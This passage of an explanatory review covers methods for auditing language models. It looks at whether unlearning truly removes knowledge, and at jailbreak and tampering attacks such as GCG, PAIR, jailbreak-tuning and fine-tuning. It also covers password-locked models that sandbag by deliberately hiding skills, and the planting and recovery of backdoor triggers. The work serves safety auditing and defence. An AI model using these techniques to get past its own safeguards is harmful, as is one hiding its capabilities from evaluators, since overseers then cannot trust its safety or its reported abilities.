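*Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a second paper with the same first author, compares soft prompts whose targets don't contain the answer with simpler methods. It gave each method one attempt per question and measured how much of the correct answer appeared in the reply. On 35 questions about Harry Potter, the original model scored 0.973 and the unlearned one 0.568. The unlearned model's score rose to 0.713 with a soft prompt and to 0.779 with an instruction to play an absolutely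 obedient agent, but fell slightly to 0.560 with GCG.

Soft prompts did worse on Llama 3, raising the score in three cases and lowering it in nine across 12 versions trained to forget facts about real people. An attack that disrupts the reply can make a model seem to know less than it does. Schwinn and colleagues partly avoided this by checking the output at every step, but that also made a lucky guess more likely to count.

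In one case in the paper, black-box questions were enough to show that the unlearned model still had a fact. The model said that the books had no headmaster of Hogwarts, but when asked who Albus Dumbledore was, it answered that he was the headmaster. The training had blocked the link from the title to the name but not the link from the name to the title.

### Text prompts can also carry information

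Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, extend the worry to attacks on text. They examined an earlier audit of a model that developers had trained to forget hazardous biology. The audit used a version of GCG to optimise a universal prefix of 100 tokens on fewer than ten questions. With the prefix, the model answered about 55% of nearly 1,300 multiple-choice questions correctly. Encoding that many answers takes about

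1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

and a 100-token prefix has room for about 1,500. On this estimate, the prefix could have contained the answers instead of reviving the model's memory of them.

The prefix has room for the answers, but they would still have to get into it. The attack used only a few questions, so it had no direct access to the answers to the others. Those answers could have entered indirectly, because the attack's loss also rewarded prefixes that made the unlearned model's activations resemble those of the original model, which still had the knowledge. An auditor can rule out this route by keeping the original model out of the loss.

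To show that a prefix can carry knowledge between models, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the whole test until it had memorised the answers. They then used seven questions to optimise a prefix on this copy. When they added the prefix to questions for the original Llama, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

They take this as evidence that the prefix injected knowledge, which is possible, but the prefix may only have made Llama better at multiple-choice tests. Repeating the procedure with a copy that had not seen the answers would help separate the two explanations. Other results in the paper show a large effect of format. The universal prefix brought the unlearned model's accuracy to 53.9% when it had to choose a letter and to 26.3% when it had to write the answer out.

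Feng and colleagues recommend that auditors always disclose an "injection budget", an estimate of how much information the attack could have added. They also want results for several question formats, because an attack that helps a model pick the right multiple-choice answer may not help it state the fact.

### Audits that withhold the answers

An auditor can keep the injection budget small by not optimising the input. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, gave each a random birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained a language model to memorise these details. They then applied five unlearning methods to some of the records. Their auditor received the unlearned model, the unlearning algorithm and the questions, but not the answers.

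Many unlearning methods train a model to make the forgotten answer less likely. If they push too hard, the right answer can end up as the least likely one, which identifies it just as clearly as if it were the most likely. The auditor can therefore reverse the usual rule for generating text:

1. Ask for the person's postcode.
2. Discard all tokens except letters and digits.
3. Choose the remaining token with the lowest probability.
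4. Add it to the reply and repeat.

After one unlearning method, the model usually answered direct questions about postcodes with nonsense, but this procedure recovered up to 97% of the postcodes the model was supposed to have forgotten. Guessing cannot explain the result, because six-character postcodes that alternate letters and digits have up to 26³ × 10³, or about 17.6 million, possible values. The attack could not have supplied the answers either, because it uses the same short rule for every person. This is stronger evidence of remaining knowledge than any of the soft-prompt results. The procedure also needs no gradients, only the model's probabilities for all tokens. However, the model learned these records in a separate round of training, and knowledge from its original training may behave differently.

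The attack in *The Tokens Remember* (2026) also leaves the wording of the question unchanged, but it changes how the text is split into tokens. A model's software normally splits text in one standard way, but other splits are possible, such as "ban" and "ana" for "banana". Unlearning often fails to carry over to these unusual splits. Across five models and six methods for unlearning or editing facts, the attack's top five candidates included the model's earlier answer 74.5% of the time. The attack used only the released model, without a copy from before the change. The auditor must be able to choose the tokens, which an ordinary chat interface does not allow.

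### Controls for a soft-prompt audit

When an attacked model gives the right answer, the answer may have come from its weights, from the attack, or from a guess helped by the wording of the question. To show that it came from the weights, an auditor has to rule out the attack and guessing.

An attack can supply the answer itself, most directly when the target text contains it. The auditor therefore chooses a target opening such as "Sure, the answer is" and checks that neither it nor the soft prompt's starting point contains the fact. Schwinn and colleagues used one fixed opening for all questions in their TOFU tests. This is safer than writing a separate opening for each question, because a fixed opening cannot hint at individual answers.

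An auditor can guard against overlooked hints with a universal attack, optimising a single soft prompt on some of the questions and reporting results only on the others. This works only if the two sets of questions are independent, and in TOFU they may not be. Feng and colleagues took a model that had never seen TOFU and trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictional authors. The model then did much better on questions about other authors, whom it could not have known, so the questions must share patterns that help a model to guess.

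Of these controls, only a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge measures guessing directly. The auditor should run the whole attack on the comparison model, with the same questions, number of steps and scoring rule, instead of reusing a soft prompt made for another model. Suppose a universal attack recovers 29% of the held-out answers from the unlearned model. If it also recovers 27% from the comparison model, the audit has found almost no remaining knowledge. If it recovers only 2% from the comparison model, most of the unlearned model's correct answers must reflect knowledge that unlearning didn't remove.

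The same comparison can expose a faulty test that involves no attack. *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) examined a common test for forgetting, which compares how well a model predicts deleted records and records it supposedly never saw. A score called the AUC is 0.5 when the test cannot tell the two groups apart, which auditors usually take as a sign of successful deletion.

Gulati and Wunder first tried the test on models that they had retrained without the deleted records, so the deletion was certain. On a set of book extracts, one of these models scored 0.257, which would have wrongly indicated that it had failed to forget. The comparison records seem to have been poorly chosen, because using records from the same source as the deleted ones raised the score to 0.523. Gulati and Wunder recommend that auditors use a test to judge unlearning only after it has given the right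 result on a retrained model.

Retraining is practical when the knowledge came from a short round of fine-tuning, as it did here, but not when a model picked it up from many pages during its original training, as with Harry Potter. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls a retrained model the gold standard but says retraining is infeasible for modern language models. An auditor can instead plant invented facts in one copy of a model, leave them out of another, and apply the developer's unlearning method to the first. This gives a clean comparison, but it tests the method on planted facts rather than the deletion the developer claims to have made.

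Developers could also supply evidence of deletion themselves. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose comparing the likelihood that the original and unlearned models assign to each record. A large drop for the deleted records and none for the others would be evidence of deletion. If an unlearning method does not produce a clear enough gap, they train the model further to widen it.

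The gap shows that the developer changed how the model treats those records, but the postcode experiment shows that a model can still reveal an answer to which it assigns an extremely low probability. The full system also keeps the original model, uses it to draft replies, and blocks drafts that the comparison flags. An auditor with access to the whole system could question the original model directly and would find that it still has the knowledge.

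## Can tampering with a model predict failures that prompts will expose?

An auditor with white-box access can tamper with the model itself instead of the prompt, either by altering its activations as it runs or by training its weights a little further. Users of a closed model can do neither, so for such a model these tests are useful only if they help predict the failures that prompts can cause.

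### Attacks on activations

To attack activations, the auditor treats the model as two parts. The early layers, f, turn the prompt x into activations, and the later layers, g, turn the activations into an output. The attack adds a change δ between them:

minimise L( g( f(x) + δ ) ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the change, the square root of δ₁² + δ₂² + … . Activations are continuous, so the auditor can use PGD as on images. If a step makes δ longer than ε, projection shrinks it to length ε. For example, with ε = 1, a change of (0.9, 1.2) has length 1.5, so projection divides it by 1.5, giving (0.6, 0.8).

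Tampering with a model can set an activation to a value that no input produces, as the toy picture classifier shows. For the picture (0.8, 0.4), its activation h was 1.2 and its score, 3h − 2, was 1.6. Lowering h to 0.6 changes the answer to "not cat". This is a real weakness, because the picture (0.6, 0.6) also gives an h of 0.6. But no picture can make h greater than 2, so no picture can score above 4. An attack that set h to 3 would produce a score of 7 and reveal nothing about how the classifier treats pictures.

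Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) note in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that real inputs cannot produce every internal state of a network. To keep their attacks realistic, they clip the altered activations to the range of the unaltered ones.

### Training against these attacks

*Latent adversarial training* uses activation attacks to make a model more robust. If y is the correct output for x and L is now the ordinary training loss, the developer looks for weights that

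minimise the average of [ max L( g( f(x) + δ ), y ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

In each round, an attack holds the weights fixed and finds a change δ that raises the loss. The developer then holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right output anyway.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues tested this method on models with *backdoors*, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. On an image classifier, the method removed backdoors triggered by a small patch without using the triggers, and did so much better than training on altered pictures. On a text classifier, the advantage was only about 1%. With some settings, the method made a language model more responsive to its trigger.

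*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a targeted attack that lowers the model's loss on a harmful reply, then trains the model to refuse despite the attack. The attack alters activations at four layers, and only at the prompt's token positions.

On Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate was 20% before any extra training, 4% after ordinary refusal training, and 1% after training that included attacks on embeddings and activations. PAIR's rates were 9%, 14% and 3%. The added training used no adversarial prompts, yet it made adversarial prompts less effective, so internal attacks and prompts must exploit some of the same weaknesses. The experiment does not separate the effects of the activation and embedding attacks.

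### Attacks on weights

A fine-tuning attack is ordinary training with a different purpose. The auditor picks a small set of examples and takes a few steps of gradient descent on the weights θ:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇L(θₜ)

Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA, a cheaper method, leaves them fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

As with soft prompts, the attack may supply the knowledge it seems to uncover. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a control for this. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, such as the years of historical events, and then fine-tuned it on four-fifths of them. They tested it only on the remaining fifth, which nobody could work out from the others. Their measure was

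recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

The rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method tested on knowledge from the model's original training, as long as the method had not damaged the model's other abilities. Most of the knowledge was therefore still in the weights.

Fast recovery is weaker evidence if the auditor does not separate the facts this way. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives examples in which the information is entirely gone, yet a single training step restores the behaviour.

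Training an unlearned model on unrelated text would rule out reteaching as the cause of any recovery, but the results conflict. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that such training almost completely restored performance. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested other unlearned models and found that it did not restore the forgotten knowledge.

### Eleven attacks on 65 unlearned models

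Che and colleagues ran the main test of whether tampering predicts the effects of prompts. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B to remove hazardous biology, and saved eight versions of the model during each method's training. Adding one published model made 65. They attacked every model in 11 ways:

- **Prompts:** GCG, AutoPrompt, PAIR, a hand-written prompt, and BEAST, which searches for suffixes without gradients.
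- **Activations:** changes to the embeddings, or to the activations at layer 5.
- **Weights:** full fine-tuning and LoRA on biology papers, LoRA on Wikipedia text, and pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero.

All the attacks were universal, which made it harder to force particular answers. The table shows the best version from five of the methods. It gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score about 25%, and a separate score out of 10 for conversation.

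| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

ELM trains the model to write as if it did not know the subject. Before any attack, the trained model did no better than guessing. The best prompt attack recovered 14 of the 46 points the model had lost, and the best tampering attack recovered all of them. Circuit breaking looked almost perfect under prompt attacks, but tampering raised the model's accuracy by 40 points.

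Adding latent adversarial training to RMU, which disrupts the activations for hazardous text, did not improve its results. TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning, was the only method that resisted tampering well, but the resulting model could barely hold a conversation.

A single fine-tuning step on 64 extracts from non-hazardous biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. According to the paper's main text, every fine-tuning attack took at most 16 steps, but the appendix lists four of the nine runs at 25 or 50 steps. The single-step result does not depend on those longer runs.

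### From tampering to prompts

Che and colleagues first checked whether models vulnerable to one attack were also vulnerable to others. They used principal component analysis, a method for finding a few combinations of attacks that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for 89% of the variation in how much the 11 attacks raised accuracy. They concluded that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

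That figure is weaker evidence about prompts than it seems. The analysis did not put the attacks on a common scale, and fine-tuning raised accuracy far more than prompts did, so differences in vulnerability to fine-tuning could account for much of the 89%. The largest component separated fine-tuning on biology from all the other attacks. Results of the prompt attacks correlated strongly with each other, at 0.78 to 0.97, but tampering attacks correlated less strongly with prompt attacks and with one another.

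The second result is that, on 64 of the 65 models, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning raised accuracy at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed attacks that it kept secret from the researchers who built the unlearned models. Fine-tuning matched or beat these attacks on 60 of the 65 models.

Che and colleagues therefore suggest using fine-tuning for a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve. But this estimate rests on an observed pattern, whereas a prompt attack gives a mathematical lower bound. On five models, the secret attacks did better than fine-tuning.

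The prompt attacks may also have been too weak for a fair test. GCG used only 10 to 50 backward passes, compared with 500 in a standard run. A longer search might have beaten fine-tuning on more of the models.

A cautious estimate can also be too high to be useful. For ELM, the estimate from fine-tuning was that prompts might reach 71% accuracy, but the best prompt found reached 38%. An auditor who assumed that unlearning had removed nothing would have estimated about 70% without running an attack. Fine-tuning adds information mainly when it fails to restore a model's accuracy, as with TAR.

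The attacks that gave the most cautious estimates were not the ones that best predicted differences between models. Pruning, training on Wikipedia text, and attacks on embeddings and activations all tended to work better on models that were more vulnerable to the five prompt attacks. Against the secret attacks, which were a harder test, the correlations were weaker. Only pruning and training on Wikipedia text still showed a clear one, and the gradient attacks on activations lost most of their predictive value.

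For the third result, Che and colleagues used some attacks to predict a model's worst result under any prompt attack. They fitted the predictions on seven unlearning methods and tested them on the eighth. With four attacks as predictors, r rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when those four could include tampering attacks, where 1 would be perfect. If r is an ordinary correlation, the predictions explained 69% of the variation, up from 59%.

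Some of this gain may come from having more predictors to choose from. The comparison used the best set of predictors from each pool, and the larger pool contained every set in the smaller one, so its best set could not do worse. Tampering results did not consistently improve predictions of average success. But the test may understate how much tampering results help predict new attacks. The two most effective prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, are so similar that one predicts the other well, and a future attack might resemble neither.

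All 65 models come from Llama 3 8B, and 64 of them are successive versions from eight training runs. Versions from the same run resemble each other, so the evidence is closer to eight independent cases than to 65. Che and colleagues do not treat the models as independent and use their p-values only as a rough guide. They also found that tampering did not reliably predict results on a different biology test after controlling for each model's accuracy on the original questions.

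A repeat of the experiment used nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on all the refusal-trained models, but the success of tampering attacks did not clearly correlate with the success of prompt attacks. With nine models, the experiment could have detected only a strong correlation.

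They also tried Cascade, a proprietary attack that spreads its request over several turns of conversation. Tampering results correlated well with Cascade's, but tampering generally did not succeed more often than Cascade. So fine-tuning gave a cautious estimate for simple prompts, but not for this stronger attack.

### Models with public weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it, so a successful fine-tuning attack is direct evidence of what people can make the model do. The same is true if the weights leak or if customers can fine-tune the model through the developer's service, although the developer can screen the training data that customers submit. For a closed model that customers can't fine-tune, a successful attack is only a reason to search harder for a prompt that causes the same failure.

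In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured the direct risk for 21 open models with up to eight billion parameters, including five with added defences. Eight of their nine attacks were forms of fine-tuning, and the other altered embeddings. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. They scored harm from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied with harmful requests.

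Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. That attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak prompt. It was the worst for 14 of the models and averaged 0.84. The embedding attack was comparatively weak against models with seven or eight billion parameters. In a smaller test, LoRA raised Qwen3-32B's score to 0.86 and Llama 3 70B's to 0.93, so larger models were not obviously more resistant.

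The limit on lost ability matters because tampering can damage a model. Without the limit, the most harmful fully fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B answered 18% of the general knowledge questions correctly, down from 59%. It complied with harmful requests but would probably have been much less useful to someone who wanted to cause harm.

One of the five defended models, a version of Llama 3 8B trained with latent adversarial training, also scored above 0.74. Sheshadri and colleagues found that such training can make prompt attacks much less effective. However, someone with the weights can still undo it. Almost all the models did about equally badly, so an auditor could not use these worst-case scores to predict which ones resist prompt attacks.

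Defences built in earlier may last longer. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text from a model's original training data and also trained the model to predict such text badly. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to bring this model up to the level of an unfiltered one as they needed for a model that had only been filtered. For open models, how much effort a successful attack takes may therefore be more informative than whether one exists.

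### Skills hidden behind a password

No one knows which prompt would best draw out a skill that a model has unlearned. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a *password-locked model*, which shows a skill only when the prompt contains a password. They then know that a prompt can reveal the skill, and can check whether an auditor without the password could have predicted this by tampering with the model.

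In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Unlocking one subject often unlocked others, even when those had different passwords.

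Fine-tuning worked less well when the example answers were poor. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score answers, usually recovered most of the skill but could fail if the locked model almost never answered correctly. An auditor testing for an ability beyond their own may face both problems.

Skills hidden by password locks may also be easier to recover than skills hidden in other ways. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models specifically to perform well with the password, which may have kept the skill easy to recover. In a toy task, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards.

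Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, unlocked such models by editing activations. They found a direction v in the same way as the refusal direction, here from activations with and without the password, and scaled it to length 1. They then set the activations' position along that direction to t, its average value with the password:

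new h = h − (h · v)v + tv

If h is (3, 1), v is (1, 0) and t is −2, the new activations are (−2, 1). The edit is the same for every question, so it can't supply individual answers. On 11 locked models, the edit recovered 94% to 101% of the accuracy gap on new multiple-choice questions, about the same as fine-tuning.

This edit needs examples of the model behaving as if unlocked, which Le and colleagues got by using the password. Two to five pairs were enough, and pairs from school science questions also worked for hazardous biology. An auditor without the password would need another source of examples, and a version of the edit that didn't use the password recovered only about 28% of the gap. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) suggests that the exact password may not be necessary. Activations saved from a wrong password in the same format unlocked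 the models just as fully, but leaving out the marks around the password reduced recovery to 60–70%.

Prompting sometimes reveals more of a model's ability than tampering does. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on two locked versions of Mistral, an open model. Full fine-tuning on a small number of examples brought accuracy to 28% on one version and 18% on the other, while putting five worked examples in the prompt brought it to 58% and 51%. The fine-tuning probably used too few examples, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. An auditor who took the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate would have greatly underestimated the models' ability.

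Le and colleagues found a more serious failure when they added circuit breaking to a locked model. With the password, its accuracy was still within four percentage points of the original's. Without the password, neither fine-tuning nor any of their activation edits recovered more than 19% of the gap. An auditor relying on those attacks would have concluded that most of the skill was missing, even though a short password would have revealed that it was intact.

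## Which hidden behaviours has gradient search uncovered?

Gradient-optimised inputs have exposed shortcuts in text classifiers, wrong and offensive completions in older language models, and backdoors in image classifiers. There is less evidence that they can expose backdoors in language models, because the most successful searches for those relied mainly on other information in the weights. In blind tests on models with hidden goals or abilities, ordinary prompts and fine-tuning worked best.

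### Shortcuts in text classifiers

A classifier can score well on a test by relying on a pattern in its training data that has little to do with the task. To look for such patterns, *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) searched for a few words that would change a model's answer on any text. Because the same words had to work on every text, the search minimised the average loss over many texts. Like the later method AutoPrompt, it used gradients to shortlist replacement words and then scored them exactly, keeping the best few combinations at each step.

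One target was models trained on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Two dogs are running in a field" implies "Some animals are outdoors". Putting the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence lowered one model's accuracy on implied sentences from 89.5% to 0.03%. On a model that the search had not used, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 0.5%.

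The models had learned that certain words suggest certain answers. Wallace and colleagues measured this with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log [ p(word and answer) / ( p(word) × p(answer) ) ]

If a third of all pairs are contradictions but 90% of the pairs containing a certain word are contradictions, that word's PMI with "contradiction" is log(0.9 / 0.333), or about 1. A word unrelated to the answer would have a PMI of zero. "Nobody" had the highest PMI of the candidate trigger words for its answer.

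Finding this flaw did not require gradients. When Wallace and colleagues chose words by PMI alone, "no" reduced one model's accuracy on implied sentences to 2.3% and "tv" reduced it to 1.5%. An auditor with the training data could have found effective triggers by counting words. Other researchers had already reported the pattern in 2018. Black-box testing would probably have worked too, because trying each of 30,000 words on 100 sentence pairs takes three million queries, which is practical for a small classifier.

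The search also missed a shortcut. It mostly failed to make the models answer that one sentence implied the other. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models give this answer when the two sentences share many words. A universal attack cannot exploit this shortcut because its fixed trigger cannot repeat the words of every sentence.

Gradient search also found triggers for models that answer questions by picking out words from a paragraph. Each trigger was a short string at the start of the paragraph, containing a false answer such as "new york" surrounded by optimised words. The model used in the search picked the false answer for 44% to 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions, and for 32% of "why" questions. The attack worked just as well when "los angeles" replaced "new york", so most of the effect came from the surrounding words.

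Wallace and colleagues then cut each question down to its first word, such as "where?". The attack now succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why". The model was largely matching the type of answer to the question word. Word counts explained little of this, since triggers built from words with high pointwise mutual information (PMI) did only slightly better than the false answer alone.

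### Prompts that meet an auditor's condition

An auditor often knows what kind of failure to look for but not the exact words. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, let the auditor describe the failure as a score, φ, and then search for a prompt x and an output o together:

maximise φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

In a search for French prompts that lead to English replies, for example, φ is the sum of a score for how French the prompt is and a score for how English the output is. The other term, weighted by λ, favours outputs that the model is likely to give in response to the prompt. A result counts only if the model produces exactly that output when it picks the most probable token at every step.

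Ordinary gradient methods have trouble with changes to the output's tokens, because the gradient for an output token measures how it affects the tokens after it but not how likely the model is to produce the token itself. For the last output token, the gradient of the log-probability term is zero. ARCA therefore computes the missing probabilities exactly, which takes one forward pass for the whole vocabulary, and uses gradients only for the rest of the objective. It averages the gradient over several random tokens, because an estimate based on the current token is poor for tokens with distant embeddings. Like AutoPrompt, it then scores the most promising candidates exactly.

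In one test, each method had to find prompts that would make a model output the name of a particular US senator. The table gives the average success rate in per cent.

| Model | Tokens allowed in the prompt | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Any | 72 | 58 |
| GPT-2 | Lowercase only | 55 | 30 |
| GPT-J | Any | 58 | 50 |
| GPT-J | Lowercase only | 41 | 26 |

GBDA never exceeded 5%. When the methods had to find a harmless-looking prompt that produced a toxic output, with no target output fixed in advance, ARCA reliably succeeded and AutoPrompt never did.

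Some results exposed factual errors. GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with the name of a senator from Texas, and "Florida governor" with that of a former governor. The search also found French phrases that GPT-2 continued in English, and hundreds of prompts that led it to make abusive statements about celebrities.

Jones and colleagues did not compare ARCA with black-box attacks. A tester could have found the outdated governor by asking about governors, but would have been much less likely to try the strings of unrelated French words. Such strings are evidence that a failure exists, but not that users will encounter it often.

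The search also finds only what the score measures. When Jones and colleagues scored toxicity with a neural network, ARCA returned non-toxic text that the network rated as toxic, so they switched to a simpler score that summed ratings for individual tokens. ARCA was also far from exhaustive. For toxic outputs of three tokens, every method failed more often than it succeeded. Some of those outputs may have been impossible to produce, but ARCA's average success rate was only 58% even on those that at least one run had produced from GPT-2.

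Of 100 prompts that made GPT-2 produce toxic text, 20 had the same effect on GPT-3, a much larger closed model.

### Glitch tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found a stranger flaw while building a gradient-based prompt generator. The generator relied on related tokens having similar embeddings, so they clustered the embeddings to check this. The same odd tokens kept appearing near the cluster centres, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. ChatGPT replied "distribute" when they asked it to repeat that token.

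The researchers found the rest mainly through black-box testing. They asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, then tested ChatGPT on the few thousand that had caused trouble. This left 374 problem tokens. About 241 were fragments of familiar words, such as the end of "physics", which ChatGPT tended to complete. The other 133 or so made the models stall, insult the user or produce unrelated words.

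These *glitch tokens* arise because developers usually choose a model's vocabulary using one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the first but rare in the second gets its own token, but the model hardly learns what to do with it. In the comments on the LessWrong post *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, readers traced several of the names to a Reddit group whose members count upwards, one number per comment.

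*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) showed how to find such tokens from the weights without computing gradients. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each training step, so the embedding of a token that never appears in training drifts towards zero. Land and Bartolo ranked tokens by the length of their embeddings, or by a similar measure for models that use the same embeddings for input and output. They then asked the model to repeat the most suspicious 2%.

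On the open model OLMo, testing all 49,575 eligible tokens revealed 191 glitch tokens, which the model almost never repeated. Testing only the 993 top-ranked tokens revealed 175 of them, or 92% of the glitch tokens with 2% of the tests. Across the models examined, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary was severely under-trained.

A gradient method later improved on this ranking. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, asked the model to repeat a token t and measured the entropy of its prediction:

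H(t) = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Entropy is near zero when the model gives one next token almost all the probability, and high when it spreads the probability over many, as often happens with a glitch token. GlitchMiner uses the gradient to estimate the entropy for the 32 tokens nearest to the current one in embedding space, then measures it for the eight with the highest estimates. It moves to the token with the highest measured entropy and repeats the process. Staying close to the current token keeps the estimates accurate.

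Among the first 2,000 tokens it tested, GlitchMiner found an average of 980 glitch tokens per model, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's method. It found more on nine of the ten models. GlitchMiner saves queries, but an auditor with only black-box access could find every token that fails the test by testing the whole vocabulary, which is feasible even for 256,000 tokens.

The number of glitch tokens found depends on the test. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 for Llama 2 7B, counting only cases where the model gave the correct token a probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues found 532 for the chat version, counting any token that it failed to repeat in three differently worded prompts.

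### Recovering a planted trigger

Unlike a glitch token, which can affect a single word, a backdoor trigger may be a long string that nobody would think to test. *Trigger inversion* searches for an input change that acts like a trigger. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that most research on detecting backdoors has dealt with image classifiers. The best-known early method for image classifiers is Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019).

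Suppose someone has trained a classifier to answer "ship" whenever a picture has a small yellow square in one corner. The auditor has the weights and some ordinary pictures, but does not know about the square or the ship. Neural Cleanse works as follows:

1. Choose one class as the possible target.
2. Create a pattern Δ, which is a full picture, and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Blend them into every ordinary picture x, so that the altered picture is (1 − m)x + mΔ.
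3. Use gradients to adjust m and Δ until the model gives the target answer for nearly all the altered pictures, while keeping the mask small. The search minimises the average loss plus λ times the sum of the mask's values.
4. Repeat the search for every other class.
5. Check whether one class needs a much smaller mask than the rest.

The comparison in the last step is essential, because a large enough patch can usually force any answer from a clean classifier. Suppose there are ten classes, and the mask sizes are 6 pixels for "ship" and 42, 45, 47, 48, 50, 52, 53, 55 and 58 for the others. The median is 49. The median distance from that figure, known as the MAD, is 4. Neural Cleanse then computes

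anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations. "Ship" scores 43 / 5.93, or about 7.3, above the usual threshold of 2. The next highest score is 1.5. The auditor would suspect a backdoor that makes the model answer "ship", even if the recovered patch did not look much like the yellow square.

Gradient-optimised inputs revealed a hidden behaviour that ordinary test pictures would not have shown. The method's main weakness is that it assumes triggers are small. A faint pattern spread over the whole picture might need a mask as large as those for the other classes.

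### When the auditor does not know the target

Neural Cleanse can try every target because an image classifier has a short list of answers. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token outputs. An auditor cannot run a separate search for each, and without a target there is no obvious loss to minimise.

The auditor can instead guess the general type of behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests, and have another model score the replies for it. This works only if the guess is right. For example, a search for harmful replies would miss a trigger that makes the model insert faulty code, unless the scoring model also recognised the faulty code.

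Even with a good loss, a gradual search may have little to guide it, because it needs partly correct triggers to have some effect. If a model ignores everything except one exact string, correcting one of several wrong tokens in a ten-token guess doesn't change the output, and the gradient doesn't show that the guess has improved.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that incomplete or corrupted versions of a trigger frequently activate the backdoor, and that in some models a single token is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that even different words could work. This makes a backdoor easier to find, but harder to trace to the original string. However, an attacker can train a model not to react to inexact triggers, and some backdoors may be impossible to find with any practical search.

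### A competition to find backdoors in chat models

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that gave auditors unusually good conditions. The organisers trained five versions of Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests, but planted a different trigger in each. Adding the trigger to the end of any harmful request made the model comply.

The contestants had the weights and knew what kind of behaviour the triggers caused. They had to submit a suffix of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. A separate model scored the replies to 2,300 private test questions, giving more harmful replies lower scores. There were 12 valid submissions, and the table shows the average score on each model for the three teams that won prizes.

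| Suffix | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |
| Cod | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |
| Krystof Mitka | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
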